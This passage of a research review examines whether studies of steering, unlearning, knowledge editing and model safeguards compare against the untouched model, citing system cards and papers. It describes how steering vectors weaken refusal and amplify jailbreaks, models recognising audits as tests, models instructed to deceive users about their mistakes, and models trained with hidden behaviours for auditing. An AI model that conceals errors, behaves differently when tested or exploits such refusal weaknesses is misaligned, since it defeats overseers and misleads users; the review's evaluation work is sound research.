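where n is the number of papers and z is 1.96. Navaie takes this as enough to show that the practice cannot be common. That seems a little strong for such a small sample, and the criterion is hard on new work, since researchers cannot cite a replication of a result that they are announcing for the first time.

Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on eight principles. One principle combines baselines with clear metrics, experimental detail and a check for robustness. Its average score was exactly 1 in all four areas of research, but a 1 does not show which of these criteria fell short. The eight papers were not a random sample, and a second coder scored only three of them.

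For steering, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes a matrix of what earlier benchmarks measure. Its rows are kinds of effect, such as language quality, task capabilities and safety, and its columns are benchmarks. Each cell records whether the benchmark measures that effect separately, only indirectly or not at all. The coverage is patchy:

- AxBench covers 500 steering targets, but the only side effects it measures are on fluency and instruction following.
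- SteeringSafety covers nine aspects of safety.
- FaithSteer-BENCH tests whether capabilities survive, but at a single intervention strength, and it leaves out side effects on language quality and safety.
- CLaS-Bench covers control of the output language across 32 languages.

So a steering study that relies on one of these benchmarks will probably miss some side effects, even if it includes the unsteered model throughout. The matrix doesn't show how many studies include that model, because a tick means only that a metric exists. The researchers drew up the matrix to show the gap their own suite fills, which is a reason to check individual cells before relying on them.

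Complaints about baselines in this field go back at least to 2024, when Pres and colleagues listed baseline comparisons among the properties missing from evaluations of steering. More recently, Ostermann and colleagues observed that steering methods are mostly compared with one another or with prompting, which suggests that the problem persists.

Xu and colleagues have a similar table for unlearning, covering nine studies and six kinds of evidence. All nine studies at least partly tested whether the target's influence had fallen and whether the model had kept its general abilities. Two did not test whether unrelated information stayed intact. Researchers who did test this often used broad scores, which can miss damage to facts close to the target. Only three studies checked whether removal lasted through later changes to the model, and Xu and colleagues count all three checks as partial.

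The general-abilities column comes closest to answering this question, because testing whether a model kept its abilities requires something to compare it with. Xu and colleagues did not record what each study used for that comparison, which might have been the original model, a retrained reference or another unlearning method. The nine studies are also a selection, and the team does not claim that independent coders agreed on the marks.

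*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 alignment benchmarks. Two trained coders who did not write the paper scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties of how a model works with its user. Their agreement was high (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.87 over 128 scores). None of the benchmarks measures whether an answer helps the user check it. A safety intervention could therefore make a model's answers harder to check without lowering its score on any of these benchmarks, whether or not the untouched model was included in the comparison. The audit is the most carefully coded of the four reviews but the least relevant to this section's question, because it examines what benchmarks measure, and the people who use a benchmark decide which models to run.

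### Developers' own reports

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards, also called model cards. Anthropic comes closest to showing a model with and without a safety measure. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November 2026, with Mythos available to organisations that apply for access.

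Mythos can therefore serve as the untouched model for measuring what the extra safeguards do. The software blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that 5.1 was the first release for which Anthropic put both versions in one benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote. The tasks involved no cybersecurity, according to paddo, so the gap is a side effect in the sense used here.

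Without such a row, people can blame the model for a change caused by a safeguard, as happened in an earlier episode. According to paddo, users complained in July 2026 that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Outside testers found that its weights had not changed. A classifier, a separate program that screens requests, was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The drop in quality was real, but users had no version without the safeguard to compare with.

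Fable and Mythos have had the same safety training, so comparing them can show the effect of the extra safeguards but not of that training. On harmlessness, Anthropic compares the 5.1 model with the previous release, Mythos 5.

The 5.2 system card has the same limitation on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the card's figures for how often a model internally treated an audit as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The rate was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Comparing releases cannot provide that estimate, so Anthropic would have to compare the same model's behaviour with and without the awareness.

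OpenAI also compares its new model with an earlier release. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The comparison covers a target effect and an important side effect, so it would be level 3 if GPT-5.6 Sol were the untouched model. Since it isn't, we can't tell whether Astra refuses fewer harmless requests because of its safety training or because it better understands what people are asking for.

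OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), according to the card's change log. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers need this information to judge how independent the tests are, but it does not make up for the missing row for the untouched model.

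The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives safety results only as percentage changes relative to another named model. For the evaluation approach and safety policies, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If each card compares one release with the last, adding up the changes over a series of cards would only give the change since an earlier release, which probably had its own safety training.

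OpenAI used to publish something closer to a no-op baseline. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework called for risk ratings before and after safety measures, and its 2024 system card for o1 gave some test results for both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions of the model. Those tests mainly covered dangerous capabilities, so they showed more about what the safety measures held back than about what else the measures changed.

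### Why the row is missing

The amount of testing required is part of the explanation, but it does more to explain why studies leave out side effects than why they leave out the untouched model. The SteerScope suite has about 47,000 test questions for each combination of steering method and strength, and the unsteered model adds one more setting to a study that already has dozens. Measuring eleven side effects instead of one or two adds more work, which SteerScope limited by running its slower tests on 50 steering targets instead of 500. The extra testing can therefore explain why a study stops at level 2, but it is a weak reason for stopping at level 1.

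Developers of large models have a better excuse because safety training may not be a separate step. A company that filters the pretraining data, mixes refusals into the instruction tuning and rewards safe answers in later training has no saved copy of the model that lacks only the safety work, and would have to train one. Anthropic could compare Fable with Mythos because they have the same weights.

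Companies may also hesitate to publish what a model can do without its safeguards. For such cases, Navaie proposes a scale of disclosure, from full publication to controlled access and delayed release. Aggregate results, which would normally include a row of benchmark scores for the untouched model, are at the public end. Navaie compares this to how drug companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish data on adverse events. Commercial pressure is harder to deal with, because a company that reports more than its rivals puts only itself at a disadvantage. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators should impose the same requirements on everyone.

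Finally, researchers may assume that an earlier paper has shown that a method beats doing nothing. This is risky because a method's effect can vary between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models four kinds of instructions, from a plain chatbot set-up to a prompt that asked for answers the user could check. Coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions had produced them. Compared with the plain set-up, the prompt raised one model's score for checkable answers to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

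## When has steering left a model worse than no steering?

In the clearest cases, a developer steers a model towards an ordinary trait and the model starts answering harmful requests that it refuses without steering. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this side effect in contrastive activation addition, which builds a vector from pairs of opposite answers. They made vectors for nine traits with no explicit link to refusal, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then tested six open chat models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, at six steering strengths and without steering. They gave the models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first as written and then inside two simple jailbreak templates, and a second language model judged which answers were harmful.

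Compared with no steering, some vectors raised the share of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. In the paper's most striking example, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests with no steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% with both that steering and a jailbreak. This example is far from typical, since steering changed the model's rate by an average of 3.3 points without a jailbreak, and by 20.6 and 15.6 points with the two jailbreak templates, across all vectors and strengths.

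Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, and reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. A developer who used the reversed vector to reduce sycophancy would therefore probably make the model harder to jailbreak. The model may also refuse more harmless requests, because one of the vectors that lowered jailbreak success sharply increased such refusals.

Li and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B with three vectors, each applied in both directions, and all six versions did worse than the unsteered model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The unsteered model got 59.6%, while the steered versions got between 51.1% and 56.0%. The paper describes the effect on general knowledge as minimal, but these drops look larger than that. Qwen2.5 7B improved in five of the six conditions, by as much as 12 points. Gains that large from unrelated vectors suggest that the score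 partly reflects something other than knowledge, such as how the model formats its answers.

### Why an unrelated vector can weaken refusal

Li and colleagues' explanation is geometric. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations carries much of its tendency to refuse. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. Call this direction r, and suppose that the model refuses when its activations h point far enough along r. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes that quantity from r·h to

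r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v)

If r·v is negative, steering moves harmful prompts towards the harmless side, whatever trait the vector was meant to represent. If r·v is positive, the model refuses more, including when it shouldn't.

In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vector changed the success of one jailbreak template. In the smallest model it explained only 2%, although the relationship did appear there under the other two conditions. Each regression has only nine points, one for each trait.

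The team also tested the explanation by subtracting from each vector its component along r and steering again. In the five larger models, this shrank the side effect by 15% to 25% on average, whereas the side effect should have vanished if that component were the whole cause. So overlap with r predicts well which vectors will weaken refusal, but removing it leaves most of the damage. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed component.

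In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that steering can do harm without any such overlap. They steered open models of 7 to 8 billion weights in 1,000 random directions each, using the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. The models complied with none of the requests when unsteered, but with random steering Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The strength used on Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1%, and the judge counted incoherent text as safe, so the harmful answers did not come from a model that had broken down. The paper's ICLR 2026 abstract gives the overall range as 1% to 13%, depending on the model and the prompt, while the first version gave 2% to 27%.

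The team also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many parts, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept. In one example, a "Portuguese" feature made the model answer in Portuguese, but the model also complied with a harmful request that it had refused before. On average, a feature produced harmful answers to between four and five requests in 100, and the worst feature did so for 35 in 100. Given that average, it is unsurprising that 817 of the 1,000 features produced a harmful answer to at least one request.

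The average for these features was 4.6%, the same as for random directions, though the two tests used different layers. If the only comparison had been with steering in random directions, the features would have looked safe.

Korznikov and colleagues compared the harmful features with a known refusal direction and found cosine similarities near zero. They reject the idea that steering works simply by cancelling that direction. Their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' apparently contradictory one if overlap with the refusal direction makes a vector more damaging but isn't necessary for damage. Consistent with this, 75% to 85% of the side effect remained after Li and colleagues' subtraction.

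### Vectors meant to make a model more useful

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors that a developer might want to use, unlike random ones. Both were made from harmless data. One reduces unnecessary refusals, and the other makes a model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They tried both on three open models with the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. These are the shares of requests that got a harmful answer without any jailbreak.

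| Model | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

Both vectors worked as intended. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma, from 9% to 6% in Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% in Llama 3. But Llama 3 was clearly better without steering, which added 146 harmful answers in a test of 400 harmful prompts and removed two needless refusals in a test of 100 harmless ones. The drop in refusals could easily be chance.

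Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One automated jailbreak method succeeded on 71% of requests against the unsteered Gemma, 90% with the JSON vector and 94% with the compliance vector. Steering had less room to raise the success rate here than without a jailbreak, because the jailbreaks already worked often on the unsteered models.

A vector against refusals predictably weakens them. The JSON result is more worrying because a developer who only wanted tidier output would probably not think to test for weaker refusals. Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the answer. A model that refuses usually does so in its first few words and then continues the refusal. They compared next-token probabilities with and without steering and found the largest differences in those first few tokens. A model that has started writing a JSON structure is already past the point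 where it would usually refuse.

They also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful prompts as harmless ones. In a late layer, about 60% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a line the team drew on a two-dimensional t-SNE map. This evidence is weaker because t-SNE distorts distances. In a preliminary test, building the vector from both harmful and harmless prompts reduced the damage.

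Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied whether developers can avoid the problem by training the vector to preserve refusals. Their target was over-refusal, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They separate three things that such a vector should leave alone:

- General specificity concerns unrelated abilities, such as fluency, knowledge and arithmetic.
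- Control specificity concerns closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests.
- Robust specificity concerns the same related behaviour under changed conditions, here with a jailbreak in front of the request.

They tested five steering methods on four open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and built the vectors partly from harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives their results for the simplest method, which subtracts average activations. Each cell shows the score without steering and then with it, as percentages, and higher is better.

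| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering reduced safety with jailbreaks, shown in the last column, in all 20 combinations of method and model, by between 5 and 30 points. In their text, Goyal and Daumé express these losses as shares of the unsteered score, so they describe the fall for Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%. The losses are a reason not to steer any model that strangers can talk to. Someone who saw only the first two columns would probably adopt the method, because it made the models more helpful with little loss of safety, at least outside the 3-billion model.

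One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, removes the part of the over-refusal vector that overlaps with genuine refusal, much as Li and colleagues did. It reduced safety with jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 for the simple method, but it also reduced over-refusal less in three of the four models. This looks like a better trade-off than the simple method, although it still made the models less safe.

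Goyal and Daumé think the problem comes from how jailbreaks change the model's activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak had activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with requests that look harmless will therefore also make it comply with jailbroken harmful ones. Adding plain harmful requests to the training examples does not help much, because their activations differ from those of the jailbroken requests.

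Another of the five methods, which trains the vector directly on example answers, sometimes failed to produce the intended behavior. With it, Llama 3.1 8B answered 22% of a second set of harmless requests, down from 43% without steering. The method also cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Goyal and Daumé searched only strengths from 0.5 to 4, so the procedure could not select a strength of zero.

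### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked beyond refusal in *STEERINGSAFETY*. Their preprint covers seven areas of safety with 17 datasets (the later version has nine). They tried to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and social bias, using five steering methods on three open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They also steered models towards answering harmful requests, which is useful for studying refusal but is not a safety intervention.

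They summarise the side effects of each vector in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average over the other datasets of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring counts a gain as much as a loss, so a high value shows that steering changed many things, but not that it made them worse. For one of the measures, whether the model picks left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, there is no agreed better direction. Entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong a conversation, and for moral and political judgements. It stayed below 2% for reasoning, so a developer who checked only a reasoning test would have missed most of it.

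Some vectors also did worse than no steering on the behavior they targeted. Siu and colleagues report the ratio of effectiveness, the improvement on the target, to entanglement. Since entanglement can't be negative, a negative ratio means that the target behavior got worse. This happened in 6 of the 30 combinations of method, model and target, excluding the harmful-request experiments. Four of the six were attempts to reduce hallucination in Gemma 2 2B. The ratios do not show how large or how certain these failures were.

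Bias was easier to steer against. The ratio exceeded 1 for 13 of 15 combinations, compared with 2 of 15 for hallucination, although the improvements were modest because the models already did well. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one kind of hallucination left the model partly jailbroken and more openly biased, even with conditional steering, which switches the vector on only for certain inputs to limit side effects.

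The widest comparison of methods is SteerScope, the test suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published in October 2026. The team tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. Four of the methods do not touch activations: two write an instruction into the prompt, and two train the model further. For each of eleven side effects, the team subtracted the steered score from the unsteered one, divided by the range of the scale, and reversed the sign where lower is better. The composite side effect is the plain average:

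composite = (1/11) × Σ (unsteered score − steered score) / range

A composite side effect of 0.10 means the eleven measures got worse by an average of a tenth of their range. The strongest steering method, A-PSR, learns a direction and varies how strongly it applies that direction from token to token. On the larger model, it raised expression of the target concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12. No activation method on either model had a larger target effect than the better of the two prompting methods without a larger composite side effect.

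Prompting may still have had side effects, and it may not have been able to do everything steering could. The table compares three of the methods on the smaller model, first in English and then averaged over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Target concept, English | Relevance, English | Fluency, English | Target concept, other languages | Relevance, other languages | Fluency, other languages |
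|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.03 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.34 | −0.58 | −0.05 |
| HyperSteer | +0.79 | −0.34 | −0.16 | +0.80 | −0.72 | −0.45 |

A-PSR made the concept appear more strongly than prompting could, but made responses less relevant, its main side effect. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the steering vector, kept its full target effect in the other languages, but its side effects more than doubled. A developer who tested only the target effect in those languages would have missed this. Of the 13 methods compared across languages, 11 lost more relevance outside English than in it, and 9 lost more fluency.

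The targets in SteerScope are arbitrary concepts that the model has to work into its answers, and few of them relate to safety. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable when a model must mention programming in a cake recipe. Goyal and Daumé make a similar objection to AxBench, the benchmark from which SteerScope takes its targets. The comparison with prompting is still fair, because prompting was tested on the same task. But the side effects of a vector for honesty may differ in size.

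At low strengths, some methods did better than the unsteered model on a few side-effect measures. These gains disappeared or turned into losses when the team reversed the vectors, so a small disturbance in just any direction wouldn't have produced them.

### Do the findings extend beyond small models?

Much of this evidence comes from small open models. Xiong and colleagues, Goyal and Daumé, Siu and colleagues and the SteerScope team tested no model with more than 9 billion weights. Korznikov and colleagues used random directions on models with up to 70 billion weights, but they tested named features on only one model, which had 8 billion. None of these studies covers a leading commercial model. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell these models rarely give to outsiders.

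Larger models are not obviously safer to steer. Li and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, and the table shows the average percentage-point change in jailbreak success.

| Model size (billions of weights) | First jailbreak template | Second jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| 14 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| 32 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. The results with the second template support this, but with the first template, the effect was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 14-billion-parameter model. Four models from one family are too few to show whether models many times larger would be more or less sensitive.

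### Where steering did better than no steering

Steering can improve a model with little measured harm, particularly at moderate strength. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) studies a common form of hallucination, in which a model ignores the text it was given and answers from memory. Without steering, the model followed the text on 46.7% of 137 questions, and steering at moderate strength raised this to 56.9%. Steering fixed 10.2% of the answers and spoiled none, though a sample this small is still compatible with a true harm rate of about 2%.

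At the next strength up, steering fixed 11.7% of answers and spoiled 1.5%. The net gain was again 10.2 points, so the average stayed the same even though some answers had started to get worse. A random vector of matched strength fixed 1.5% and spoiled 2.9%, which suggests that the gain came from the real vector's content. Prompting the model to rely on the text did almost as well as moderate steering, at 55.5%, and further training did much better, at 75.9%.

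Whether the steered model is better overall depends on the texts it will be given. Goyal and Daumé also steered models to rely on supplied text, and found that the steering made them easier to mislead with irrelevant passages. This effect cannot show up in a test where the supplied text is always right.

Steering can also strengthen safety directly. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used it to make a model more resistant to a jailbreak prompt, but warns that steering along the same direction with the opposite sign may make the model less resistant.

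The strongest results for honesty come from larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They told each model in its instructions that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and should deflect questions about it. An affected user then asked what had happened. Steering raised Llama's honesty score to about 62–77 out of 100, depending on the method, while its writing quality stayed at 87–89.

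The baseline in this experiment is a model under instructions to deceive, so steering had a lot of room to help. The result shows that steering can repair a misbehaving model, which is a different matter from improving a well-behaved one. For the second case, the cost to ordinary abilities matters more, and here the method made a difference. The plain method adds the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues' alternatives first measure how far a token's activations h already point in the honest direction v, which has length 1. In one version, if that projection ρ = h·v is below a threshold m, they move it to a target value s:

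h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Tokens that already look honest stay unchanged. The plain method damaged general abilities most and made the model repeat itself in long conversations. The selective methods caused much less of both problems, although the version above still reduced Llama's abilities somewhat when used to steer it towards honesty.

The team then used the same honesty vector for auditing on AuditBench, a benchmark of models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours. An AI investigator tries to identify these behaviours. With no steering, it found the hidden behaviour at a rate of 0.42 to 0.44. With one honesty-steering tool, the rate was about 0.35 to 0.39, so an auditor would have done better with no steering than with that tool. With Herbster and colleagues' vector, the rate was 0.83 to 0.91.

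## When has editing a model's knowledge left it worse than no edit?

Unlike a steering vector, which a developer can switch off, a knowledge edit stays in the weights, so each new edit is made to weights that earlier edits have changed. A single factual edit usually does little measurable harm. The worst results come from models that received hundreds or thousands of edits, and some of those models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions.

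### How a damaged model can pass the usual tests

Researchers usually score an edit as percentages on the three checks described earlier: success on the original prompt, success on paraphrases, and locality. An unedited model would score close to zero on the first two and exactly 100% on locality. Only locality can reveal harm, and it usually covers short factual questions. A model can keep its answers to those questions and still get worse at arithmetic or at writing coherent sentences.

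The success scores can also be lenient. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have usually counted an edit as successful if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. In one of the paper's examples, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edit would count as a success even if a badly damaged model gave "English" a probability of 0.2% and "French" 0.1%, with the rest spread over nonsense.

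### Why edits add up

MEMIT and its relatives are "locate-then-edit" methods: they find where the model recalls a fact and change the weights there. As Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explain, these methods treat a weight matrix W as a memory in which Wk = v. The key k is the list of activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value v carries what the model knows about that subject. The editor searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then calculates an update Δ such that

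(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

The calculation also penalises changes to the values of a sample of other keys. MEMIT does this for many facts at once.

Every other fact passes through the same matrix. If another subject has the key k′, its value moves by Δk′, and after t rounds of editing it has moved by

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)k′

Each term may be tiny, but the terms need not cancel. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) tracked the edited layers under two methods, ROME and MEND, and found that the weights moved steadily further from their original values. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, tries to prevent the damage by allowing only updates for which Δk′ is close to zero on a sample of facts worth keeping.

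### A thousand edits and the facts nobody touched

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and the documents sometimes contradict what the model remembers. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests whether editing some facts changes how a model handles such conflicts over other facts. In the main experiment, Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B and then tested it on 174 facts that the unedited model knew reliably, none of them about an edited subject.

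For each fact, Anand put a passage in front of the question and measured

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive M means the model favours the alternative. Some passages agreed with the model's memory, some reported a genuine update, some contained a false claim, and some backed a false claim with unsupported authority. The question, the passage and both answers were the same before and after editing, so only the weights differed.

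If a model can tell these passages apart, M should vary widely between cases. After editing, the values bunched together. The average hid much of this because M rose for some facts and fell for others, so Anand compared the standard deviation before and after editing. Anand also ranked the choices by margin size, calculated the error rate at every cut-off from the most confident choices to all of them, and averaged these rates.

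Error on the most confident quarter of choices rose from 0.217 to 0.342. Overall error rose about a third as much, so a system that answers only when it is confident would lose more accuracy than the overall figure suggests. In the table, LoRA is fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and the random change is a sham edit of the same size as a real one.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread relative to no edit | Rise in average error across cut-offs |
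|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.628 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random change | 0.625 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.628 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.605 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.275 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

MEMIT looks like better evidence than gentle LoRA, which Anand treats as the cleanest case because its MMLU score matched the untouched model's to four decimal places. The LoRA model's perplexity tripled, and random changes severe enough to raise perplexity to 26 produced about four fifths as much harm (0.088). The MMLU scores are also all multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions, too few to rule out a loss of a few points. With MEMIT, Anand could compare the edited model with one that random changes had damaged slightly more on both MMLU and perplexity. MEMIT still narrowed the spread far more than the random changes did, with a difference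 in the ratio of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.45).

The effect also appeared in ordinary answers. Anand gave the models three documents for each question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 0.592 without edits to 0.471 with gentle LoRA and 0.454 with MEMIT. Real searches rarely return such an even mix of good and bad documents, so the loss in normal use is probably smaller.

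After 1,000 edits, three of the five pairings of model and method fell to about chance (0.25) on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.275), MEMIT on Mistral 7B (0.243) and a more aggressive LoRA on Mistral (0.213). Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked normal. Anand used the methods' published settings, except that MEMIT and AlphaEdit used 20,000 samples instead of 100,000 to estimate which keys to protect, which may have made them more destructive.

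The collapse also varied with the order of the edits. When Anand made the same 1,000 edits in two other orders, AlphaEdit scored 0.245 and 0.518. After 100 edits it had scored about the same as the untouched model, so a developer who stopped testing there would have missed the collapse.

### Do the edits work outside the test?

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, so the no-op baseline was zero. They made one edit at a time, starting from the original model each time. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but under realistic conditions the average was 38.5%. That is still a clear gain over doing nothing. The standard test is easier in four ways:

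- It asks the question in exactly the words of the edit, with no other instructions.
- It supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer while the model predicts the later ones, so mistakes cannot build up. This is called teacher forcing.
- It cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer.
- It gives credit for partly correct answers.

With ROME on Llama 3 8B, success fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to end its answer itself instead of having it cut off. One edited model named the right physicist as the first Nobel laureate and then kept repeating the name. Part of the gap therefore comes from models that learned the fact but didn't stop after stating it.

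Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to each of three models. On average, the edited models gave the new answer 9.3% of the time and kept 21.3% of their answers to unrelated questions. With no edits, those figures would have been 0% and 100%.

Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models had learned the new facts at all. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, then added "not" to the test prompts. A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also edited models with the negated sentence and tested them with the plain one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B, edited with MEMIT, produced the target word.

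| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Only the first column should be high. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits use a shortcut, linking the name to the target word regardless of the words in between. This is plausible given how these methods choose the key. A model that processes text from left to right has the same activations at "Darrieux" whether the next words are "is" or "is not", so the edit takes effect in both cases, and only later steps could distinguish them.

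The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, given the 6.2% on Wiki-CounterFact. The main results tables also have no row for the unedited model, which might make the same mistake of completing "is not" with "French". This matters less for the last column, because an unedited model would rarely give English as Darrieux's mother tongue.

The missing row for the unedited model matters more in a second test, which asked models whether the new fact was true or false. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, gave the new answer to 93.4% of the plain Multi-CounterFact prompts but called the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. An unedited model that knew the old fact should call the new one false every time and score zero, so the edit may have helped even though the score is below the 50% expected from guessing.

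Some edited models also return to the old answer when the prompt mentions it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an encyclopedia summary of the old answer before the question. Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, then gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases, although its edit success was 100% without the summary. The team had selected cases prone to this problem, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The model is no worse on those questions than with no edit, but a developer who relied on the edit success score would think the error was fixed.

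### Edits made for safety

Researchers have also tried to use knowledge editing to make models refuse harmful requests, which they call detoxification. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed DINM, a method that needs only one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply. It finds the layer whose activations differ most between the two replies, then adjusts a weight matrix there until the safe reply becomes likely. A penalty discourages the edit from changing the model's answer to one ordinary question.

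DINM raised the share of safe replies to other harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama 2 7B and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral 7B. The side effects looked modest, although Mistral's summarisation score fell by a fifth, from 16.4 to 13.0.

Those side-effect tests left out ordinary requests. In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added a measure of how closely the edited model's replies to harmless instructions match the original model's. They also measured fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself, on harmless requests. These are their results for Llama 3 8B.

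| Method | Safe replies to harmful prompts (%) | Similarity on harmless requests (0–100) | Fluency | Knowledge questions | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.0 | – | 7.89 | 64.8 | 25.8 |
| FT-L (fine-tuning one layer) | 90.6 | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0 | 25.5 |
| DINM | 99.4 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0 | 25.2 |
| ToxEdit | 98.6 | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7 | 26.1 |

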